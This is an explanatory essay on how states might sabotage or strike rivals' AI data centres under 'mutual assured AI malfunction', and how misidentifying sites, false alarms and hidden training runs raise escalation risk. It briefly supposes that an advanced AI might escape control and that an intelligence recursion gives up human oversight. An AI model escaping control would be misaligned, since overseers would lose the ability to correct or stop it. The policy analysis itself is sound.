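# Escalation risk from attacks on AI data centres: mistaken targets, hidden training runs and the pressure to strike first

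## Why a state might attack another's AI data centres

A state that fears a rival's lead in artificial intelligence might attack the data centres where the rival develops it, and the damage could set off a wider war. Much of the present debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers. The paper predicts that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it reached superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

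### The targets

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, with the electrical supply and cooling that keep them running. Ordinary data centres hold websites, bank records and company email. AI data centres hold mostly specialised chips, which operators use for training and inference. In training, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data to produce a model, adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write software. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its day and occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

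Inference is easy to spread across sites, because any site with suitable chips and a copy of the weights can handle a request. Training is harder to spread, because the chips work on different slices of the data but adjust the same weights, so they have to exchange results constantly. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so developers have mostly packed the chips together.

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the size of these sites. It estimates that the largest in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, while the whole city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Colossus 2 in Memphis is next with 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. These figures are rough, with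 about four in five such estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, up from a record of about 100,000 in September 2024.

A large AI data centre is a fixed target. The Abilene site needs $32 billion and more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Sites of this size give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional weapons, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

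Developers concentrate computing power in large sites partly by choice. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run, about ten times the present capacity of New Carlisle, spread across sites near 23 gas power plants and linked by a 4,800 km fibre-optic network. A large site also need not be used for training. Operators can divide one among many users and jobs, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A site's power capacity therefore helps an observer judge whether it could host a frontier run, but is much weaker evidence that one is under way.

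Most of the large sites listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* are in the United States. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, also listed there, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. So for now the sites most worth attacking are mainly in one nuclear-armed state, and the states with the strongest motive to attack them include two others, China and Russia.

### The argument for sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from what a state stands to lose if a rival gets superintelligence first. If the rival keeps control of it, Hendrycks and Khoja expect that its AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, perhaps including weapons that cancel out nuclear deterrence. Strategists call a lead that no rival could resist a "decisive strategic advantage". American promises to use such a lead peacefully would not reassure Moscow. If the rival loses control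 of the superintelligence, everybody is in danger, including the rival's own allies. A government can therefore conclude that it should stop the project even if it is quite unsure which outcome is more likely.

A state might attack mainly because it fears a rival's "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people, each generation designing the next. A developer that reached this point a few months before others might gain a very large lead. It would also have given up most human oversight, so an intelligence recursion also carries the greatest risk of losing control of the AI.

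The next step in the argument is that a capable state can disrupt a rival's frontier project. Such a project depends on a few expensive sites and a fragile supply chain for chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. Because the state also has a motive, it will threaten disruption, and the leading state will respond by holding back or negotiating.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney give the clearest account of how that last step should work, though they doubt the conclusion. In their scenario, the United States leads China in AI. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather slow its AI development than fight China. If both preferences hold and each government knows it, the two settle on restraint.

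The case for attacking a rival's AI data centres depends largely on how big the rival's lead could become. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind when they wrote, that it could probably steal a finished model's weights if it wanted to, and that nuclear powers could harden their arsenals against whatever the leader invented. If they are right, nobody gets a decisive advantage, and bombing a data centre makes little sense. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI leads AI research, could break this pattern, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves described how such research could speed up progress or make a temporary lead last. Nobody can settle this from past experience. But the risk of an attack depends less on who is right than on what a frightened government believes, and a government could wrongly believe that a rival was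 about to gain a decisive lead.

It is somewhat unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates the claim that states already live under a crude form of MAIM from the claim that they should deliberately build a better one. He doubts the forecast in particular, since it requires every major power to take superintelligence seriously, believe that its rivals do too, and expect them to act. Hendrycks and Khoja defend both claims. They argue that the race itself creates the temptation to sabotage, and their proposals, which include inspections and siting data centres away from cities, are meant to make it less dangerous. If they are right about the temptation, the risk of attacks remains even if MAIM is a bad policy.

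### The ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the threatened acts as an escalation ladder, the ordered steps by which a conflict grows.

Espionage is the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. Intelligence services find out what a rival is building, where, and how far it has got. States routinely spy on each other, and spying damages nothing, although stolen model weights alone can narrow the gap between two countries. The second rung is covert sabotage, which delays a training run or spoils its result. The attacker hopes that the owner will blame faulty engineering, or at least will be unable to prove otherwise. The third is an overt cyberattack that disrupts the project, and the fourth is a kinetic strike with weapons such as missiles, drones or bombs. The highest rung is broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

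Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the less escalatory measures to achieve a good deal. As Mowshowitz reads them, they think a well-resourced sabotage campaign could delay a project by a matter of months. He is not confident of even that, because developers keep backups and AI systems will increasingly check each other's work. It is also unclear what a few months' delay would achieve. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue the training elsewhere. These doubts make the situation more alarming when a state is convinced its survival is at stake, because if quiet measures fail, only more escalatory ones remain. Mowshowitz thinks that firing missiles at many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, possibly nuclear war.

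Secret sabotage can also fail as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that where talks have failed, a state can use an early act of sabotage to show its rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival realises it was sabotaged. If a developer blames bad hardware for a ruined training run, its government will face the next, more violent step without the warning that the attacker thinks it gave.

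### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) rests on retaliation. Each of two nuclear powers has a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker with its surviving weapons. Neither side attacks because it couldn't gain by doing so.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to attack a rival because of what the rival is building, even if the rival has attacked no one. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works as intended when governments do nothing in peacetime, but MAIM fails if a government sees a rival approaching superintelligence and does nothing.

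Wildeford and Delaney don't think the nuclear precedent is very reassuring. They list seven conditions that made mutual assured destruction work and find that sabotage of AI projects clearly lacks several of them and may lack the rest.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear act that calls for a response | A launch | Progress comes in small steps, none of them equivalent to a launch |
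| Visibility in time to react | States can see missiles coming | A rival may miss a concealed site, or see the site and misjudge the model |
| Known attacker | Plain from the attack | AI-run attacks could imitate another state's methods |
| Means of reply survive | Very likely | Unknown |
| The reply works | Very likely | Owners can rebuild or move |
| The weapon stays under control | Inert until someone fires it | An advanced AI might escape control |
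| Both sides understand the arrangement | Yes | Not yet |

They also doubt that a threat to attack data centres would be believed. The leading state can try to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, and a saboteur that is not confident of success has even more reason to hold off.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They say the parallel with MAD was "pedagogical", a way of introducing the idea, and that the case for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. In their view, a state doesn't need to be able to survive a first strike to sabotage a data centre. The saboteur doesn't need to be identifiable either, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it couldn't name the culprit.

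The reply answers some of the listed objections but does not resolve the problem of visibility. MAIM depends on visibility more than MAD did, because a would-be attacker has to judge an unfinished research project, whereas under MAD a state had to detect missiles in flight. Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). One consequence of poor visibility is false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it also makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any AI race. Their point about attribution holds for deterrence but does not settle the risk of escalation, because a government that has just lost a data centre will want to know whom to punish and may choose wrongly.

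Sabotage is also a smaller penalty than nuclear retaliation, which would harm an attacker far more than it could hope to gain. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts under threat or carries on and is sabotaged. If that is the whole penalty, a determined government may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force the racing state to spend heavily on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. They add that if it refused all demands, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". But then much of the deterrence comes from fear of those steps, which are at the top of the escalation ladder.

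### An earlier proposal

The idea of bombing data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who has written about the dangers of AI for two decades, replied in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that six months was far too short. He expected that superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone could use for a training run, and a register of all the relevant chips sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear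 exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

The press made Yudkowsky's proposal sound like a preference for nuclear war, as in Vice's headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky objected that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He wanted the coalition to destroy the site with a conventional strike even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, so the nuclear risk lay in the owner's response. He also wanted the coalition to announce this position well in advance so that the owner would not mistake it for a bluff.

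Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM both rely on an announced readiness to destroy a data centre before it produces anything. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce one rule on every country, including its own members, and rejected appeals to national advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on national advantage, with each power guarding against domination by the other and no treaty needed at the start. That makes MAIM easier to imagine today, but it also leaves each government to decide whether to strike based on its own intelligence and fears. Yudkowsky was more candid about the risk, saying outright that his policy might lead to a nuclear exchange, though he thought it worth adopting anyway.

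### Kinds of attack and kinds of mistake

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM a form of "preemption", but most of the attacks it envisages would be preventive in the stricter usage of military scholars. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes a rival is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the rival to be too strong later and prefers to fight now. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive.

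A strike on a half-finished training run is normally preventive, because the rival is running computers and has not moved any weapons. International lawyers generally accept genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually reject prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja try to overcome this distinction by arguing that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments today see AI training as ordinary business and missile strikes on data centres as completely unacceptable.

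Prevention also requires more of intelligence services. To assess a future imbalance, they have to predict what a rival will be able to do, and will want to do, some way ahead, whereas for an imminent attack they look for troops, aircraft and orders. For an AI project, that means predicting what a model will be capable of before its training is finished.

Misidentification is mistaking a site for something else, such as believing that a cloud data centre serving hospitals and shops houses a frontier training run, and striking it for that reason. A false positive is an alarm over a threat that does not exist, and a false negative is a failure to notice a real one. A government that fears false negatives is more likely to accept false positives. Misattribution occurs when the state whose data centre is damaged blames the wrong party, or takes an accident such as a fire or a power failure for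 an attack. Misidentification and misattribution could occur in the same crisis if one state struck the wrong building and the victim then retaliated against a country that was not responsible.

Entanglement makes each of these escalation risks worse. It means that nuclear and non-nuclear uses, or military and civilian ones, share sites, networks or weapons. If an army rents computing power in the same data centre as a bank, an attacker who aims at one also hits the other, and the victim has to guess which was the target.

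Whether this is a serious danger depends on three questions of fact. Can outside observers distinguish a frontier training run from other work in large data centres, and how often would they be wrong? Does hiding or fortifying a developer's work make an attack less likely because the rival cannot find or reach the target, or more likely because the rival assumes the worst and acts early? If one nuclear-armed state struck a data centre on another's territory, what would keep the fighting below the nuclear level?

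## How a data centre could be mistaken for a frontier training site

An outside observer can usually work out how big an AI data centre is, but finding out what its chips are doing is much harder. A government considering a strike needs to know what they are doing, and it is most likely to hit the wrong site if it guesses from size.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI's dataset is the most detailed public attempt to track these sites, and its *Methodology* describes how analysts recognise a data centre from above. They look for cooling equipment around or on top of the buildings, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. A warehouse can have the same large flat roof, but it has lorries and loading bays along its edges instead.

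Cooling is the most useful of these features, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate the power available to the computers. They found seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. They then divide the estimated power by the power each chip needs to get computing capacity. They often don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner has recently bought.

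Epoch AI's cooling model works well on average but can be badly wrong for a single site. Where Epoch could compare the model with other evidence, it gave between 77% and 118% of the reference figure. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, it first gave 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the mistake because the figure was obviously wrong for a building of that size, but an error of 50% would have been harder to notice.

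Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the dataset in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later it covers 99, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computers. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 has risen from 946 megawatts to 1,246, which puts that site ahead of New Carlisle and shows that the ranking of the largest sites can change within weeks. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so more than half is probably at sites the dataset does not list.

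The gap is much wider for China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on the same data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 that Epoch AI covered at the time, and attributed the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. American intelligence agencies presumably know of many more, because they have better satellites and secret sources.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to estimate when each building at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, started work. Moving fans leave coloured smears in some of these images, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 there was water vapour above some of the cooling towers at Building 1, while Building 4 had no vapour and a crane over it. By May the fans at Building 4 were turning and cars were parked outside, so the analysts marked it as operational. They also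 noticed that one of the three zones lacked the cooling that AI chips would need. These observations are decent evidence that the chips are running, but no evidence that they are training a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst, also finds that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poor for following activity, because a finished data centre changes little on the outside. The analyst doubts that anyone could reliably find large data centres from scratch this way, since many look too generic. A photograph taken during construction may show where the rows of racks will stand, but photographs can't show the chips once the roof is on.

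### Power, permits and purchases

Power records can correct a bad reading of an image. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Permits for generators and gas turbines are especially helpful, though mostly in places that require permits and put them online.

A data centre's grid connection can be a poor guide to how much power it uses. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a substation next to a data hall may serve its neighbours, and the hall may get its power from a plant far away. Estimates based on cooling equipment can also be imprecise. For xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, they ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. That is precise enough to tell a giant site from a small one, but not to show whether a site has exceeded an agreed limit on computing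 power.

Company announcements are less reliable evidence of a data centre's progress than they seem. In April 2025 Khazna, which builds data centres in the Middle East, announced that the steel structures of its site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates were complete. Images from earlier that month showed that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had originally promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A rival that believed the original date would have expected the computing power more than a year too soon.

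An observer who could measure a site's electricity use from hour to hour would learn more. Average use at the sites in the dataset is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. Power use might rise by day at a site that serves customers and stay about the same around the clock during a training run, but this difference disappears if operators fill the quiet hours with other jobs to avoid leaving expensive chips idle. Thermal images have the same limitation, because training and inference both produce heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should help to show whether a hall is working.

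Chip purchases are the best guide to how much computing power a country or company could have in total. They are a much weaker guide to where the chips are, whether the buyer has installed them, and how it plans to use them. Even the type of chip at a site is often an estimate, and the owner may not have filled all the racks. Epoch AI assumes that chips fill about 76% of the available places at Horinger, based on a reported average for the surrounding district.

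### Staff, messages and insiders

To find out what a site is for, a government has to learn about the people who use it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest collecting information on the work of a developer's scientists, and list workplace messages, staff devices and facilities as targets for spies. They think such spying is easy at most AI companies, where one undisclosed flaw in staff phones or messaging software would be enough.

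Staff movements are the weakest of these signals. If a company moves its best specialists in automated AI research to a new team, it probably has a project in that area. But researchers rarely need to be near the chips, so the move doesn't show which data centre the project uses. The cars outside a data centre mostly belong to technicians and builders, who would be there whatever the chips were doing.

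Intercepted messages can be far more specific, and could reveal that a run is under way, which sites it uses and what its developers hope to achieve. But the developers may be wrong about what the run will produce. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict, so a spy who read every message could know the whole plan and still not know whether the model would be dangerous.

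Developers also exaggerate. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller observes that companies have strong incentives to play up what artificial general intelligence (AGI) will do, because this attracts investment. AGI means AI that matches people at most mental work. A foreign analyst must judge whether a chief executive's talk of imminent superintelligence is a plan or a sales pitch. The staff's private conversations may not show which it is, because they may believe the pitch and repeat it.

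An insider can explain what messages leave out, such as whether the engineers trust a surprising test result. But insiders can be mistaken or lie, and even a well-placed one knows only one company. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. However, many Chinese developers publish their models, so anyone can test what they can do.

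Spying deep enough to reassure a government about a rival's project often collects information that would also help that government copy it. A developer that finds a spy on its network can't tell why the spy is there, and may well assume theft or the start of sabotage.

### Why size does not show use

A data centre's AI chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next, or run the many smaller experiments that come before a large training run. Epoch AI says the sites in its dataset may be used to "experiment on, train, and deploy AI models".

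Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model attempts many tasks, such as fixing software bugs. A program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights so that it succeeds more often. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. Even an observer who knew that most of a site's chips were doing inference could therefore not rule out a frontier training run.

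Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites than ordinary training, because some of the chips need less contact with each other. A group of chips can produce attempts at tasks for a while with one copy of the model, send back the results and then receive updated weights. A frontier run might therefore use part of each of four sites, none of which stands out. Epoch AI counts clusters of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, which may or may not share a network. Its list covers places where a run could happen, and the number of runs may be larger or smaller than the number of places listed.

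### Four kinds of mistake

A government could mistake a data centre built to serve users for one built to train frontier models. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia. The whole project is meant to reach about a gigawatt. With a leading developer, a remote location and one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips, the site resembles what a worried analyst might expect of a Chinese superintelligence project. But according to people familiar with the plan, DeepSeek wants the chips for answering users' requests and currently has no plans to train on them. Satellite images could not have revealed this, and the building would look the same if DeepSeek later decided to train there.

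A government could correctly identify a frontier training site but misjudge how far along the work is. Once training is finished, the developer can quickly copy the weights to other sites, and a strike after that destroys expensive hardware but leaves the model intact. The opposite error is to treat a site as urgent before its chips have arrived. There may also be no single moment at which a model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that if dangerous abilities require a huge initial training run, rivals have a good chance of seeing it coming, but a small amount of further training on an existing model might give them very little warning. In that second case, the large site would have done only the earlier training, and the run that produced the dangerous abilities could take place somewhere much less conspicuous.

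An attacker could be wrong about who owns a data centre or who rents it. Epoch AI's analysts ran into this problem while looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, where Amazon and Microsoft also had sites. The tenant is even harder to identify, because AI companies rent a lot of their computing power and often keep the arrangements secret. In one version of its dataset, Epoch AI names an owner of the chips for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative.

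Tenants can also be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, cautions that a system's location does not necessarily show who uses it, because customers can reach it remotely through the cloud. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia and the United States attacks the site to stop a Chinese training run. The attack harms Malaysia, the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and any other tenants. If the Chinese company's lease ended the month before, China loses nothing, and the United States has started a conflict with a country that was not part of the AI race.

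A government could also identify a site and its chips correctly but misjudge what the site can produce. Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100 equivalents, using the maximum speed on each chip's data sheet. This is a sensible way to compare hardware, but developers don't reach that speed in practice, and some chips fall further short than others. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. An American analyst who only added up data-sheet speeds would overestimate what a Chinese site could do, and would underestimate a developer that had found a much more efficient way to train.

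### Arnold's two errors

Arnold describes a hypothetical false alarm that begins with chip purchases. American agencies notice that China is buying unusually large numbers of advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington activates its plans for sabotage, and China retaliates. Such a mistake would not require incompetence, because the agencies count the chips correctly and are wrong only about their purpose.

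Arnold also gives a real example of a surprise in the other direction, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 competed with leading American models, although DeepSeek had developed it at considerably lower cost and with much less infrastructure. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Share prices fell sharply, and Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

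R1 is only moderately good evidence of an intelligence failure, since officials who express surprise in public may not have seen everything their agencies knew. It is better evidence that the indicators were inadequate. Someone watching chips, computing power and data centres had no strong reason to expect R1, because the important changes were in the methods. Arnold wants governments to track new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data just as closely. That is good advice, but methods have no visible structures, such as cooling towers, to observe. A method can exist as a few pages of notes and a piece of code, so following it takes intercepted messages or insiders, both of which have drawbacks.

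DeepSeek ended the surprise by publishing its model. A government that kept such a model secret could leave its rival unaware of it for much longer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control and contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think this is unlikely. They expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise their work. This has mostly been true so far. It is least certain to hold when a developer believes it is close to a decisive lead and knows that its rivals might attack, which is the situation MAIM addresses.

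A government that thinks missing a rival's training run could lead to permanent domination by that rival may willingly accept more false alarms. How bad that trade-off is depends on how many large data centres are harmless.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2 of 100 large AI sites host a training run that a rival would think justified an attack. The rival has a good intelligence service, which flags 90% of the sites with such a run and wrongly flags only 10% of the others.

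On average it flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 of the dangerous sites and 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 of the harmless ones. Of these 11.6 flagged sites, about 16% are dangerous. If the rival attacked every flagged site, about five out of six attacks would hit the wrong target.

A leader told in the briefing that "our method catches nine out of ten dangerous sites" could easily conclude that a flagged site has a nine in ten chance of being dangerous. The actual chance is about one in six, because harmless sites are so much more common that, even with a low error rate, the method flags more of them than dangerous ones.

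The table shows what happens if the intelligence, or the world, is different.

| Case | Real sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case: flags 90% of dangerous sites and 10% of others | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Misses nothing: flags 100% and 10% | 2.0 | 9.8 | 17% |
| Fewer false alarms: flags 90% and 1% | 1.8 | 0.98 | 65% |
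| Two independent checks, each flagging 90% and 10%, and both must agree | 1.62 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Nervous service: flags 99% and 30% | 1.98 | 29.4 | 6% |
| Starting case, but 10 of the 100 sites are dangerous | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |

The list of flagged sites becomes much more accurate if the service cuts the share of harmless sites it flags from 10% to 1%, but hardly improves if it catches every dangerous site. Even at 1%, about a third of the flagged sites are harmless. For nine out of ten flags to be right, the service could flag only about one in 490 harmless sites. The nervous service, which does what a frightened government might ask, produces a list that is almost entirely wrong.

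The row with two checks is the most encouraging, since real agencies investigate further before they recommend anything drastic. But requiring both checks to agree raises the share of dangerous runs that the service misses from 10% to 19%. The row's figures also assume that the checks are independent. If one analyst flags a site for its enormous cooling plant and another for its enormous power supply, the second flag adds little, because both reflect the site's high power use. An intercepted message about the purpose of a run would add much more to a satellite image than a second image would.

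The result depends as much on the starting assumptions as on the arithmetic. An agency would normally concentrate on sites used by the few developers capable of a frontier run, rather than treat all 100 alike, and the proportion of dangerous sites among those might be far higher than 2%. If it knows which developer to worry about and has a source there, it may only have to choose between three or four buildings. The example fits best when a government knows little beyond a site's size, power and chips. That is roughly what the public can see of China today, and nobody outside the agencies knows how much more information they have.

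There is also no settled definition of a "dangerous run". Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence needs red lines that a rival can monitor and that correspond to something it wants to prevent. A limit on the size of a site is easy to monitor, but a site that exceeds it may be harmless. A ban on training models with advanced hacking ability is much closer to what rivals fear, but an outsider can't check compliance without access to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that states need to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". They mostly propose inspection and other kinds of openness between rivals, which the rivals would first have to accept.

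### Making military AI recognisable

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe explain why such access is harder to agree on for AI than it was for nuclear technology. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Civilian and military uses look almost the same, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell them apart. AI is also part of so many other activities that a close examination reveals much more, from trade secrets to military weaknesses.

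Nuclear reactors and enrichment plants are specialised facilities, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much about their tanks or aircraft. To verify what an AI model is for, however, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the security risks of openness will outweigh the benefits, and that states will prefer to compete and keep their military work hidden.

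They also expect AI to make military and civilian versions of other technologies harder to tell apart. An army could adapt a civilian drone network to military use much faster when most of the changes are to software. An uncrewed warship does not need the cabins and other features that help distinguish a warship from a cargo vessel.

They hope governments can deliberately restore some of the differences. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos in remote areas, while the space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Anyone with a satellite could then tell them apart. Each country made these changes because it wanted missiles that would survive an attack and rockets that could lift heavy loads, and the visible difference was a by-product.

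Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of the leading AI states and companies that would deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI systems and run those systems on distinct hardware and separate networks. They might also require military systems, but not civilian ones, to explain their decisions in a way a person can check. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the same standards. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members attach conditions to their nuclear exports. Companies would join because they wanted access to government contracts and feared losing markets if they stayed out.

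The proposal would particularly reduce the danger from mistaken attacks on civilian sites. If an army ran its AI in its own recognisable buildings, an enemy in an ordinary war would be less likely to hit a bank's computers by mistake, and a government that lost a civilian site would have better reason to think the attack was an error.

A watermark on military systems would do much less to identify a frontier training run. The runs that worry Hendrycks and colleagues are likely to take place at private companies, on ordinary commercial chips, with no military label because the work is not yet military. The absence of a watermark would correctly indicate that such a site was civilian, but that would not reassure a rival afraid of superintelligence. It also proves little if the rival suspects cheating.

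Vaynman and Volpe say a cartel could work only if cheating does not bring a large advantage, a secret lead does not last long, and the first state to reach AGI does not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries. They think these conditions will probably hold, because they expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. But a government seriously considering bombing a data centre would probably believe that none of the three will hold, since one that agreed with Vaynman and Volpe would have little reason to attack.

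## Hidden training runs and why concealment raises the risk

A state that fears an attack on its AI projects could try to protect its most important training run by keeping it secret. But rivals may suspect a secret run without being able to confirm it, even in a state that has none.

### How feasible a hidden run is

Large AI data centres are hard to hide, and a frontier training run needs a great many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images are enough to find most undeclared sites with 10,000 H100 equivalents or more, which draw at least 10 megawatts, if the owners are not trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much less likely to be found, because the buildings look more ordinary and there are many more of them to check. If owners are actively hiding their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think existing methods cannot rule out a site with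 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The 10,000 figure comes from one piece of open research, a program that sorts satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

A hidden site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would match the largest known site of September 2024 but have only about 7% of Colossus 2's current capacity. All else being equal, a run that took two months on all of Colossus 2 would take about two and a half years at the hidden site.

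Chip sales give a rough upper limit on what a state could hide. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could not be much bigger than that, and it is probably far smaller, because a cluster of a million chips would need nearly all the missing ones.

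Some of the missing chips are in China, where American export controls forbid their sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. Many of these chips are probably scattered, though a worried American analyst would naturally wonder whether some were in a secret project. Reporters found dozens of dealers, one of whom described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. The largest scheme on Epoch AI's list allegedly involved about 141,000 H100 equivalents, which American prosecutors are still trying to prove.

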